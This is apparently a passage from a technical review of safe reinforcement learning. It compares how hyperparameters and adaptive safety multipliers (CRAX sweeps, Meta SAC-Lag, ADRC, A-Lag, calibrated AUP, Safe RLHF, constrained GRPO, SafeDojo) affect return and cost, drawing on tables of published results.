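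**Return.** The settings that left cost unchanged had a large effect on return, above all in Point Push.

| Change from the base settings | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| clip 0.1, not 0.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | has no clip |
| entropy bonus 0, not 0.005 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| entropy bonus 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
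| policy learning rate 0.0001, not 0.0005 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| policy learning rate 0.001 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |

The costs for the results in this table all lie between 21.1 and 26.4, while PID's return varies by a factor of 20. The multiplier corrects the cost, but no comparable mechanism corrects poor learning of the task. The 2019 Safety Gym experiments showed the same contrast across robots.

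The safety settings had smaller effects on the same task:

| Setting | Values tried (base value in the row's second column) | Base | Return at each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier learning rate, PPO-Lagrangian | 3, 10, 30 | 3 | 32.1, 39.4, 23.7 |
| K_P, PID | 1, 10, 30 | 10 | 37.4, 20.8, 30.1 |
| K_I, PID | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.01 | 38.2, 20.8, 36.3 |
| Starting κ, P3O | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.01 | 57.1, 47.9, 34.0 |
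| Growth factor of κ, P3O | 1.05, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.1 | 63.3, 47.9, 28.8 |
| Temperature, FOCOPS | 0.5, 1.5, 5 | 1.5 | 71.2, 52.8, 36.0 |
| Multiplier learning rate, FOCOPS | 0.3, 1, 3 | 1 | 55.5, 52.8, 53.2 |

For every algorithm except Sauté, no safety setting changed return by more than a factor of about 2.5 on any of the three tasks. This figure partly depends on the ranges swept, since removing the entropy bonus is a more drastic change than tripling a gain. But the difference between safety settings and other settings remains over equal ranges. A tenfold change in the policy learning rate changed PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push by a factor of five, compared with 1.7 for a tenfold change in the multiplier learning rate.

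This seems to contradict the warning from the USL experiments that learned multipliers are sensitive to their learning rate, but differences between the two studies could explain it. CRAX allowed a cost of 25 per episode, so a multiplier that overshot could come down again. The USL study set the limit close to zero, which leaves little room for that correction. Its agents also learned from stored experience. The CRAX sweep started at the base value of 3 and tried only higher rates, so it doesn't show what happens when a multiplier reacts too slowly.

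Tomilin and colleagues rate FOCOPS the least sensitive method. Its multiplier learning rate, which its inventors had not swept, made almost no difference on Point Goal or Point Push and little on the arm task. The temperature mattered on Point Push. A value of 0.5 gave the highest return on all three tasks, although in the 2020 experiments it had done 12% worse than the published default of 1.5. FOCOPS's one outright failure was on the arm task, where its return fell from 112.9 to 22.8 without an entropy bonus.

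All three swept tasks suit FOCOPS. On two other tasks in the main comparison, at the easiest level, it scored far lower than PPO-Lagrangian, with 877 against 8,974 on a walking task and 0.4 against 15.5 on a task for a six-legged robot. Nobody swept its settings on those two tasks, so it is unclear whether it fails there at every setting or only at the base ones.

### What a one-at-a-time sweep can miss

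On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian earned 25.3 with the base settings, 81.2 with a lower clip and 70.1 with a larger entropy bonus. Nobody tried both changes together. The gains might add up, or they might cancel, since a lower clip slows the policy's changes and may already keep it exploring for longer. Three values for each of the five shared settings give 243 combinations, and changing one setting at a time from the base covers 11 of them.

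Each result also describes sensitivity around only one base configuration, which may be a poor one. On the arm task, P3O exceeded the limit at all three discount factors with a clip of 0.3. With a clip of 0.1 and the base discount factor, it met the limit comfortably, with a cost of 22.1. It might also meet the limit at the other discount factors with this lower clip, but the sweep did not test those combinations. The same problem applies to the multiplier learning rate, because its right value depends on the policy's learning rate, according to the USL study. A full grid would also make it possible to calculate the sensitivity measure of Adkins and colleagues.

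The best values often lay at the edge of the range tested. The lowest clip value gave the highest return for all three PPO-based methods on all three tasks, so an even lower one might do better. Omi and colleagues checked for this problem in their own study of 160,000 training runs. The best tenth of their runs were hardly more likely than the rest to have a setting within 5% of a boundary.

Noise is a more serious problem. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on each task and measured how uncertain the average would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three seeds and about 22% with five. On Point Push and the arm task, two of the three tasks in the sweeps, the first three seeds happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

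At the base settings, P3O's return on the arm task was similar in the two three-seed sweeps, at 28.9 in the first and 31.4 in the second, but it was 98.6 in the main comparison, which used ten seeds. The sweeps' largest effect for any safety setting outside Sauté was also on this task, where increasing P3O's starting κ from 0.01 to 0.1 raised return from 31.4 to 76.5. Both figures are below the ten-seed result for the base value, so the effect may be largely noise. All five swept methods did better on this task with ten seeds than with three, which suggests that something besides chance may have differed between the two sets of runs.

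Noise tends to exaggerate differences between settings, so it doesn't much weaken the claim that safety settings matter little. It does make the sweeps unsuitable for choosing a value of K_P, since the base value did worse than both a lower and a higher one.

### Equal settings and unequal tuning

In its main comparison, CRAX ran every algorithm with the same settings, taken from a library whose developers had tuned them for walking robots without any cost limit. The entropy results show that sharing settings isn't even-handed, because the ranking can depend on the value chosen. On Point Push with an entropy bonus of 0.005, FOCOPS came first of the four swept methods, with 50.3 against 25 to 34 for the others. With a bonus of 0.02, it came last, with 29.3 against 70 to 75.

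Tomilin and colleagues note that lowering the clip alone moved three methods past FOCOPS on this task. Their main results nevertheless use the base clip of 0.3, and from those results they name P3O and FOCOPS as the strongest methods. The ranking holds for those settings, but the sweeps give good reason to doubt that it would hold if each method had its own hyperparameter search.

Such reversals are common in ordinary policy learning. Omi and colleagues tuned ten algorithms across 114 datasets of recorded behaviour. On the 49 datasets where they also ran the original implementations with published or recommended settings, tuning moved the algorithm IQL ahead of BCQ on both summary measures. Simple imitation of the recorded behaviour, which often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons, became much more competitive.

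The importance of the learning rate also varied greatly between their datasets, and CRAX shows the same pattern on a small scale. Except for Sauté and one run with a very large entropy bonus, every return on Point Goal was between 26 and 38. Someone who swept only that task would have concluded that none of the settings mattered much.

Published defaults are a weak substitute for tuning, partly because the same number can mean different things in different programs. SafePO sets the multiplier's learning rate to 0.035 and uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step so that the multiplier moves by roughly that amount however large the violation is. CRAX sets the rate to 3 and multiplies it by the average excess cost per step. This is equivalent to applying a rate of 0.003 to the excess over a whole episode in Point Goal, 0.0015 in Point Push and 0.015 in the arm task, because their episodes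 differ in length. Copying either program's rate into the other would greatly change the algorithm's behaviour.

A default can also carry over an assumption from the tasks it was chosen for. In their comparison with SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues list a ν of 2 for FOCOPS, the same value its inventors had found best as a cap on the penalty weight in speed-limit tasks. With a cost limit of 0, FOCOPS had a final average cost of 88 on Point Goal and 86 on Car Goal. If the 2 was a cap, it may have stopped the penalty from growing. Spoor and colleagues needed a weight of 4.67 to bring cost down to 10 on Point Goal, though they scaled the gradients differently. In CRAX, where the cap was 100, FOCOPS stayed within its cost limit of 25 on a harder version of the task.

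Tuning each algorithm separately has taken too much computing time for most safe reinforcement learning studies, but faster simulation changes this. Running all 243 combinations of the shared settings, with three seeds each, would take about four days for one algorithm on one graphics processor at the speed CRAX reached with plain PPO on the arm task. The same number of steps would take about four months at 20,000 steps per second, the highest speed that Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium.

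## Methods that adjust their own safety settings

Faster simulators shorten a hyperparameter search, but they help little when an agent must learn on a real machine or faces tasks that nobody could simulate in advance. Several algorithms therefore adjust more of their safety settings themselves. Meta SAC-Lag learns its own safety threshold, the ADRC multiplier computes part of its own update rule, and two methods from 2026 keep adjusting the penalty weight after training ends.

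### Learning the threshold

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. An episode ends at the first violation, and a neural network called a safety critic predicts how likely the agent is to fail soon. The average prediction must stay below a threshold ε, which works much like a cost limit. The safety critic's discount factor is 0.6, so a failure ten steps away counts for only 0.6% as much as an immediate one.

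Designers normally choose ε and the entropy bonus by hand. Meta SAC-Lag adjusts both by calculating how a small change in either would have altered the policy's latest update. Let R be the predicted return, C the average predicted failure, and g_R and g_C the directions in which the policy's parameters φ raise each of them fastest. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The multiplier moves by the ordinary rule, new λ = λ + β_λ · (C − ε), where β_λ is its learning rate.
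2. The policy takes a step with the new multiplier, new φ = φ + β_φ · (g_R − λ · g_C).
3. The algorithm draws a fresh batch of stored experience and calculates how a slightly higher ε would have changed the new policy. A higher ε would have made λ smaller, so the policy would have moved further along g_C. The algorithm then moves ε in the direction that raises λC − R.
4. It moves the entropy bonus in the direction that raises R − λ(C − ε) at the start of an episode.

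With plain gradient steps, step 3 comes to roughly

new ε = ε + k · (λ · |g_C|² − g_R · g_C)

where k is the product of three learning rates. Suppose g_R and g_C point the same way, with lengths 5 and 1, so that riskier behaviour earns more return. The bracket is then λ − 5. While λ is below 5, the return outweighs the penalty and ε falls, which makes λ rise faster. Above 5, ε rises and the constraint loosens. The threshold therefore settles where penalty and return balance, at a failure rate that nobody chose. A designer who uses this method gives up the main advantage of a limit, its plain meaning.

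Honari and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. The table compares it with the same algorithm using a fixed threshold they tuned for each task. The failure rate is the share of episodes that ended in a violation, measured over a window during training.

| Task | Fixed threshold: return, failure rate | Learned threshold: return, failure rate | Starting multiplier for both |
|---|---|---|---|
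| Humanoid with a speed limit | 956, 0.42 | 813, 0.49 | 10 |
| Robot closing a drawer | 2.2, 0.69 | 63.1, 0.20 | 10 |
| Car circling between walls | 11.7, 0.10 | 13.8, 0.31 | 100 |
| Arm pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6, 0.66 | 7.5, 0.004 | 1,000 |
| Hand rotating an egg | 128.7, 0.21 | 115.4, 0.11 | 100 |

The learned threshold was better on both measures in two tasks and worse on both for the humanoid. In the car task, it raised return by 18% but tripled the failure rate. Its large gain in the box task is less impressive because another multiplier method with a fixed threshold scored 6.6 there and failed in only 6% of episodes.

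The thresholds that Honari and colleagues tuned by hand all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so one value near 0.5 might have worked for every task. The tuned starting multipliers ranged from 10 to 1,000, and Meta SAC-Lag used those tuned values. It therefore automates the threshold, which varied little, but still leaves the designer to set the starting multiplier, which varied a hundredfold. The designer also picks learning rates for the policy, the multiplier, the threshold and the entropy bonus, and the study includes no sweep of these. Honari and colleagues mention that earlier work used the same technique to tune the multiplier's learning rate, so a later version could automate that too.

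They then trained a real robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and pour it into another cup, counting collisions and spills as violations. They also trained four agents in simulation, with different combinations of rewards and constraints, and ran them on the arm. Extra reward terms for smooth movement raised the success rate. Treating a spill as a violation made the arm move less jerkily. The agent that learned on the real arm, without the extra reward terms, did about as well as those trained in simulation.

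This is rare evidence from a physical machine, but no other algorithm learned on the arm for comparison. Honari and colleagues report success, jerk and acceleration, but not how many spills and collisions happened during training. A designer deciding whether to train on real equipment would most want to know those numbers.

### Correcting for disturbances in the cost

The ADRC multiplier, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026, keeps the designer's cost limit but changes how λ responds to it. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control, an engineering technique from the 1990s.

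At the start of training, an agent's cost may be far above its limit, and a rule that responds to the whole gap at once makes λ jump. ADRC instead sets a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit at a speed c_r. If the cost starts steady at 75, the limit is 25 and c_r is 0.1 per update, the target is about 62 after ten updates and 30 after forty. A cost of 60 at the tenth update therefore brings no extra penalty, although it is more than twice the limit.

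The other part is an observer, a running estimate of everything besides λ that is pushing the cost up or down, such as noise and changes in the policy. The algorithm infers this disturbance from how the cost has been changing and corrects λ for it. The result has the form of a PID rule with these gains:

K_P = k_ap + ω · k_ad

K_I = ω · k_ap

K_D = ω + k_ad

The designer picks k_ap and k_ad, and the algorithm calculates a minimum for ω, the observer's gain, from the measured costs. Zhang and colleagues say that this removes the need to retune for each environment. But the designer still sets three numbers, c_r, k_ap and k_ad, which is as many as with PID and two more than with the ordinary update. Both PID and ADRC also use smoothing coefficients, a delay and a cap on λ, so ADRC saves work only if the same values suit many tasks.

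The calculation of ω is also sensitive to noise. The minimum ω is at least (L − k_ap)/k_ad, where L is the largest ratio seen so far between a change in the cost's acceleration and a change in the cost. Because L is a maximum, two noisy updates with nearly equal costs could raise it for the rest of training. With the study's values of k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, an L of 1.1 gives an ω of at least 100 and a K_I of at least 10, compared with a K_I of 0.01 for the PID update in the same study. Some of ADRC's low costs may therefore come from a much stronger penalty rather than better anticipation.

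The main comparison covers 12 tasks for three simulated robots, four learning algorithms and five seeds, with one set of values throughout and a limit of 25. It counts violations over the whole of training. With PPO as the learning algorithm, four of the tasks gave these results:

| Task | Ordinary update: episodes over the limit, average cost | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90%, 84 | 85%, 69 | 50%, 34 |
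| CarCircle | 47%, 34 | 53%, 31 | 21%, 19 |
| RacecarGoal | 81%, 54 | 72%, 49 | 47%, 30 |
| RacecarPush | 58%, 36 | 71%, 50 | 47%, 29 |

ADRC roughly halved the violations in CarButton and CarCircle, though its average cost still exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks. The advantage was smaller with DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience. In RacecarButton with DDPG, agents broke the limit more often under ADRC (85% of episodes) than under the ordinary update (76%).

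It is unclear how much reward, if any, ADRC gives up. On the speed-limited hopper with TRPO, it earned 25% less reward than PID during training. Its average cost was 12, compared with 24 for PID, so it was more cautious than the limit of 25 required. In a separate test of the trained agents, however, ADRC earned a third more reward than PID.

Zhang and colleagues also varied c_r on two tasks. The table gives average cost over training.

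| Rule | CarPush, PPO | CarPush, TRPO | RacecarGoal, PPO | RacecarGoal, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.9 | 26.2 | 53.4 | 61.5 |
| PID | 34.7 | 22.0 | 46.4 | 26.2 |
| ADRC, c_r = 0.05 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 20.8 |
| ADRC, c_r = 0.1 | 13.5 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 19.0 |
| ADRC, c_r = 0.15 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 21.2 |
| ADRC, c_r = 0.2 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 26.9 | 23.7 |
| ADRC, c_r = 0.25 | 22.1 | 22.5 | 34.0 | 23.4 |

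In RacecarGoal, every value did better than both older rules, the result Zhang and colleagues stress. In CarPush, c_r = 0.15 did worse than the ordinary update with both algorithms. With PPO in CarPush, raising k_ap from 0.1 to 1 increased the cost from 13.5 to 48.3, far above either older rule. A designer who changed the defaults could therefore lose everything the method gains. In the same setting, the cost goes from 13.5 to 30.4 and back to 13.5 as c_r rises in equal steps. A smooth effect of c_r would not produce this pattern, so chance probably accounts for much of the variation.

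Mistakes in the published tables add to the doubt. For three of the four learning algorithms, the same figures appear under CarPush in one table and under CarGoal in another, and for two of those algorithms the PID and ordinary rows are swapped. ADRC has the lowest cost in both versions, so the mistakes affect the ranking of the older rules more than the evidence for ADRC.

### An adaptive weight against a fixed one

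In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) compared an adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight on the same trained networks. Their agent is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it learns by imitating recordings of a teacher that explores and then solves many tasks. On a new task its parameters stay fixed, but it improves from one episode to the next because its input includes its own history of actions, rewards and costs.

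Their method, A-Lag, adds a second output that predicts the immediate cost of each action. It then makes costly actions less likely:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability · exp(−λ · predicted cost)

If two actions are equally likely and their predicted costs are 1 and 0, the agent takes the costly one 43% of the time at λ = 0.3 and 27% of the time at λ = 1. The multiplier starts at zero on each new task and changes after each episode:

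new λ = λ + η · (episode cost − budget) / largest budget

The algorithm keeps λ between 0 and λ_max. If η is 10, the budget is 20, the largest budget is 50 and the episode cost is 45, λ rises by 5.

The tests covered a grid with a hidden goal and obstacles (DarkRoom), two navigation tasks in which the robot cannot sense goals or hazards until it touches them, and two running tasks with a hidden speed limit. The test tasks differed from the training tasks. In the grid and navigation tasks, for example, goals and hazards were mostly near the centre during training and near the edges in the tests.

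Kwon and colleagues picked the fixed weights by trying eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. They discarded any value that was above λ_max or gave a return clearly below that of an agent without a penalty, then kept the remaining value with the fewest violations. In CarGoal no value passed, so they used the one whose return came closest. The table shows averages over three seeds on the test tasks.

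| Environment | Fixed weight | λ_max | Fixed: return, cost | Adaptive: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 1 | 0.831, 3.47 | 0.832, 3.45 |
| PointGoal | 1 | 30 | 0.150, 10.17 | 0.164, 9.69 |
| CarGoal | 0.3 (none passed) | 10 | 0.484, 13.29 | 0.461, 11.80 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.3 | 10 | 220.8, 3.94 | 218.5, 3.59 |
| Ant | 10 | 30 | 274.4, 3.49 | 286.4, 4.08 |

The adaptive version's cost was 1% to 11% lower in four environments and 17% higher with the ant. Its return was about 5% lower in CarGoal and 1% lower with the half-cheetah. Overall, the fixed weight did nearly as well as the adaptive version.

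Even the small advantage may not come from adapting. The rule for fixed weights allowed no clear loss of return, while the adaptive multiplier λ could rise to a ceiling, λ_max, at which the agent lost up to a quarter of its return. On the training tasks, λ peaked on average at 25% to 46% of λ_max. In CarGoal, that means at least 2.5, compared with a fixed weight of 0.3. A fixed weight of 2.5 might have reduced the cost just as much. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a fixed multiplier matched in size to the adaptive one.

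Kwon and colleagues present A-Lag as needing no choice of λ for each task, which is true within an environment. Between environments, the designer still needs to find λ_max, the largest value up to which return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty. They found it with the same sweep that gave them the fixed weights. For η, they tried three multiples of λ_max in DarkRoom and kept the smallest, λ_max itself, for every environment. Across the five environments, the fixed weights varied by a factor of 33 and λ_max by a factor of 30, so on this evidence the adaptive method's setting transfers no better than a fixed weight.

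A-Lag also penalises only the immediate cost of an action. An action that is safe now may lead to a less safe state, and in the two navigation tasks a larger fixed λ sometimes increased the number of violations.

### A guarantee on the long-run rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply online adjustment to attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty on changes in what an agent could still achieve. At each step their agent picks the action with the highest value of utility minus λ times the penalty. It then observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is a bad outcome, and updates the weight:

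new λ = λ + η · (loss − τ)

Here τ is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will accept. With τ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one bad outcome. The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a method for controlling a decision rule's error rate without assumptions about how the data are generated.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

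average loss = τ + (final λ − starting λ) / (η · T)

Suppose there is some weight λ̄ above which the agent always chooses a harmless fallback action, such as doing nothing. Whenever λ is above λ̄, the loss is 0 and λ cannot rise. One update adds at most η, so λ never goes above λ̄ + η if it starts below that level. Therefore

average loss ≤ τ + ((λ̄ − starting λ)/η + 1) / T

If λ̄ = 5, λ starts at zero, τ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the second term is 51/T, so the agent may cause up to 51 bad outcomes beyond its allowance while λ adapts. The bound is about 10% after 1,000 steps and 5.5% after 10,000. Overman and Bayati give an example in which every step is harmful until λ reaches λ̄, so no better bound of this kind is possible for the rule.

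The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, but it needs several conditions:

- The fallback action must always be available and never cause a loss.
- Every other action must have a penalty above zero, because no weight can deter an action that the penalty misses.
- The numbers of possible states and actions must be finite.
- The agent must observe its true loss after every step.

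The last condition can be relaxed. If losses arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/T. Random errors in the observed loss add a term that shrinks over time, but a monitor that consistently misses harm can add an error that does not shrink.

The bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee any return, so an agent that always does nothing satisfies it. A larger η tightens the bound, but in practice it makes λ swing between values that make the agent reckless and values that make it idle. The bound also depends on the units of reward, because λ̄ is the largest gain in utility over the fallback divided by the penalty. If utilities in the example were ten times larger, λ̄ would be 50, the allowance for adaptation would grow from 51 bad outcomes to 501, and the bound after 1,000 steps would be 55%. The scale term in the original AUP would not help with this.

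Overman and Bayati compared their method with a fixed weight in a gridworld where an agent crosses cells inhabited by eight species. The species are numerous in summer and sparse in winter, and the agent cannot observe the season. They published 70-step runs from identical starting points, with a fixed λ of 0.2 and a target rate of 22.5%.

| Season | Weight | Harm | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
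|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | fixed | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | adaptive | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | fixed | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | adaptive | 55 | 12 | 36 |

The adaptive agent did less harm in summer and explored more in winter, as the designers intended, but across both runs it did slightly more harm, 116 against 107. The loss records only whether a step harmed anything, and the controller targets a fixed rate of harmful steps, so it lets the agent take more risks when the surroundings are safer.

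The gridworld also seems to violate one of the guarantee's conditions. Harm counts every creature in the cell where the agent ends a step, even if the agent stayed put, so waiting can cause harm. That may be why the fixed-weight agent did more damage in summer even though it waited longer.

Overman and Bayati say that their method does not suit extremely rare catastrophes. This is because the update rule lowers λ a little at every step without a bad outcome, so the agent needs occasional failures to stay cautious. Unless the designer sets a floor at zero, λ can become negative, and the agent then gains from departing from the fallback.

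### A target and a speed in place of a weight

Three of these methods require a person to choose a target and a speed of adaptation instead of a fixed penalty weight. With Meta SAC-Lag, a person no longer has to choose the target but still has to choose the speed.

| Method | Target | What sets the speed | What the algorithm responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SAC-Lag | none | four learning rates and a starting multiplier | predicted failures and return |
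| ADRC | cost limit | c_r, k_ap and k_ad | measured cost and how it is changing |
| A-Lag | cost budget | λ_max, which also sets η | cost of the last episode |
| Online calibration of AUP | rate of bad outcomes | η and the starting weight | outcome of each step |

Like any cost limit, such a target means the same thing in a new task, though meeting it there may be impossible or may sacrifice most of the return. The speed settings still have much of the weight's old problem because, like the ordinary multiplier's learning rate, they depend on the task and the scale of its rewards. ADRC has the best evidence of transfer, with one set of values used on 12 tasks, but its sweep in CarPush shows that nearby values can give much worse results. None of the four studies took a speed setting tuned in one environment and swept it again in a new one to measure how far the old value fell short of the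 new best.

An agent can do harm before it finishes adapting. ADRC's results include every training episode, and A-Lag's include the first episode of each task, when λ is zero and the agent has no extra protection. The bound for AUP quantifies the harm done while λ adapts. Including this harm is better practice than reporting only the finished agent's results, as long as the measure covers severity as well as frequency. For A-Lag's ant, switching on the multiplier cut the share of episodes over budget from 21% to 18%, but the average overshoot in those episodes rose from about 7 to 12, and total cost went up.

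## Safety multipliers in language models and robot foundation models

Developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model, like designers of simulated robots, need a way to set the weight between two scores. One measures how helpful an answer is, or whether a robot finished its task, and the other measures harm. Sweeping over weights takes a lot of compute here because each trial means training a model with billions of parameters. The harm score also usually comes from a second neural network, since harm in a written answer is much harder to count than a robot's contacts with a hazard.

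### Safe RLHF and its seven fixed weights

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and a language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) added a cost limit and a learned multiplier to this procedure. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that a reward model could learn from the helpfulness judgements and a cost model from the harmlessness judgements. The cost model also learned to give safe answers negative scores and unsafe answers positive ones.

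They updated the multiplier by a proportion of its current value:

new λ = λ · exp(α · λ · (average cost − limit))

The starting value of λ also affects how fast the penalty responds. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 5 above the limit, λ rises by 22% if it starts at 1 but by only 11% if it starts at 0.5.

After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. To test whether the multiplier was necessary, the study also trained with each of seven fixed weights, and GPT-4 compared the results with the original model's answers.

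| Fixed weight | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | too much emphasis on helpfulness, at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1, 2 | a better balance, but smaller improvements than with the learned multiplier |
| 5, 10, 100 | too much emphasis on harmlessness, at the expense of helpfulness |

This was early evidence that a learned multiplier could do better than a coarse search over weights. But the multiplier had settings of its own, which the comparison did not vary and which Dai and colleagues changed between rounds:

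| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

### Calculating the multiplier before training

RLHF normally includes a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the model close to its original version. For any given λ, this penalty gives the best policy a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability · exp((reward + λ · safety) / β)

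Here, the safety score is the cost score with its sign reversed. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to find λ without training anything. Suppose a model initially gives two answers equally often. The risky one has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1, and the cautious one has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 1. For an average safety score of 0.5, the model must give the cautious answer three times as often as the risky one. With β = 1, the ratio of cautious to risky answers is exp(2λ − 1), which equals 3 at λ ≈ 1.05. With β = 0.1, the same target needs λ ≈ 0.55. The right multiplier therefore depends on another hyperparameter, but recalculating it takes almost no computation.

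For a real model, the calculation averages over many prompts. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They then calculated λ for eight safety targets and fine-tuned a model with each value. The measured improvements in safety were close to the predicted ones. A designer could therefore use the stored scores to compare targets, then train only once.

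The method found a stable λ with about 600 prompts for reasonably large targets, but it overestimated λ with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict targets. This is probably because strict targets depend on very safe answers that the original model rarely writes. Errors in the cost model affect the result unless they shift the costs of all answers to a prompt equally. Those errors cancel because the target is defined as an improvement over the original model. The designer still has to choose that target. A later method, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), avoids fine-tuning by applying the trade-off while a frozen model generates its answer.

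### Normalising reward and cost separately

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use the network that PPO trains to estimate future reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that this normalisation can distort a safety weight if the developer combines reward and cost before normalising.

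In an example with four answers, rewards are 0 or 10, costs are 0 or 1, and λ = 1 is meant to give the two goals equal importance.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reward − cost | Normalised after combining | Normalised before combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Helpful, safe | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Unhelpful, harmful | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.09 | −2 |
| Helpful, harmful | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0 |

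When the developer combines reward and cost before normalising, training encourages the helpful but harmful answer almost as strongly as the helpful and safe one. Reward has ten times the influence of cost because its spread is ten times larger. On another prompt, with rewards of 0 and 1, the same λ would give reward and cost equal influence. Normalising each score before combining them gives equal influence on both prompts, much as rescaling the cost gradient does for simulated robots.

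Separate normalisation also increases the penalty for each harmful answer as harm becomes rarer. In a group of 16 answers, the gap between a harmful answer and a safe one is 2 units if half the answers are harmful and about 4 if only one is. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective.

They tested it first in a gridworld with lava and a battery that runs down, using five seeds and a limit of 1% for each kind of violation. Combining before normalising pushed violations almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising before combining gave steadier training and let violations rise towards the limit.

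They then fine-tuned a model with three billion parameters to drive in a simulator built from recorded scenes. The learned multipliers had a target of 99% for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. Before reinforcement learning, the model's overall score was 0.651 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weights | Combined first | Normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
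| Fixed, chosen from the model's earlier behaviour | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Learned | 0.743 | 0.774 |

Normalising first helped in every row. Learned weights helped more, but they were compared with only two fixed settings, which are too few to show what a search would have found. Both fixed settings left the model worse than before. The best version stayed on the road in only 92.8% of scenes. PPO with a learned multiplier scored 0.737 here and did slightly better than the new method on a harder set of synthetic scenes (0.536 against 0.516).

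The third test used school mathematics problems and did not involve safety. The reward favoured short answers, and correctness was the constraint. When normalisation came first, the share of correct answers rose from 64% to 71% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 75% to 80% in one with three billion and from 73% to 89% in one with seven billion.

### SafeDojo: a multiplier for a robot foundation model

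A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes how to train such a model without real collisions. Training takes place in a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each proposed movement. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt at the task is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities.

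The policy generates 16 attempts for each situation. The algorithm normalises their rewards and costs separately, then combines them with a learned multiplier. The cost limit is 0.2 and the multiplier learning rate is 0.05.

The developers compared the method with six others on 16 simulated tasks, then moved the obstacles and tested again without retraining. They also ran five tasks on real robot arms, with ten trials each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded without a collision.

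| Method | Approach | Simulation | Obstacles moved | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | imitates collision-free demonstrations | 39.0 | 43.4 | 10 |
| AEGIS | filters unsafe actions | 28.5 | 30.5 | 16 |
| PPO | reward only | 39.9 | 43.3 | 14 |
| SafeVLA | constrained learning, no video model | 45.0 | 49.5 | 36 |
| WMPO | video model, no constraint | 44.9 | 46.1 | 18 |
| WoVR | video model, no constraint | 37.6 | 44.0 | 22 |
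| *SafeDojo* | video model and learned multiplier | 53.3 | 49.6 | 70 |

The advantage over SafeVLA was clear in the first simulation and on the real robots, but it almost vanished when the obstacles moved.

The developers tested three starting values for the multiplier on one simulated task. They used a fourth value, 0.3, in a separate test of the method's components on the same task.

| Starting multiplier | Task success | Success without collision |
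|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 (chosen) | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

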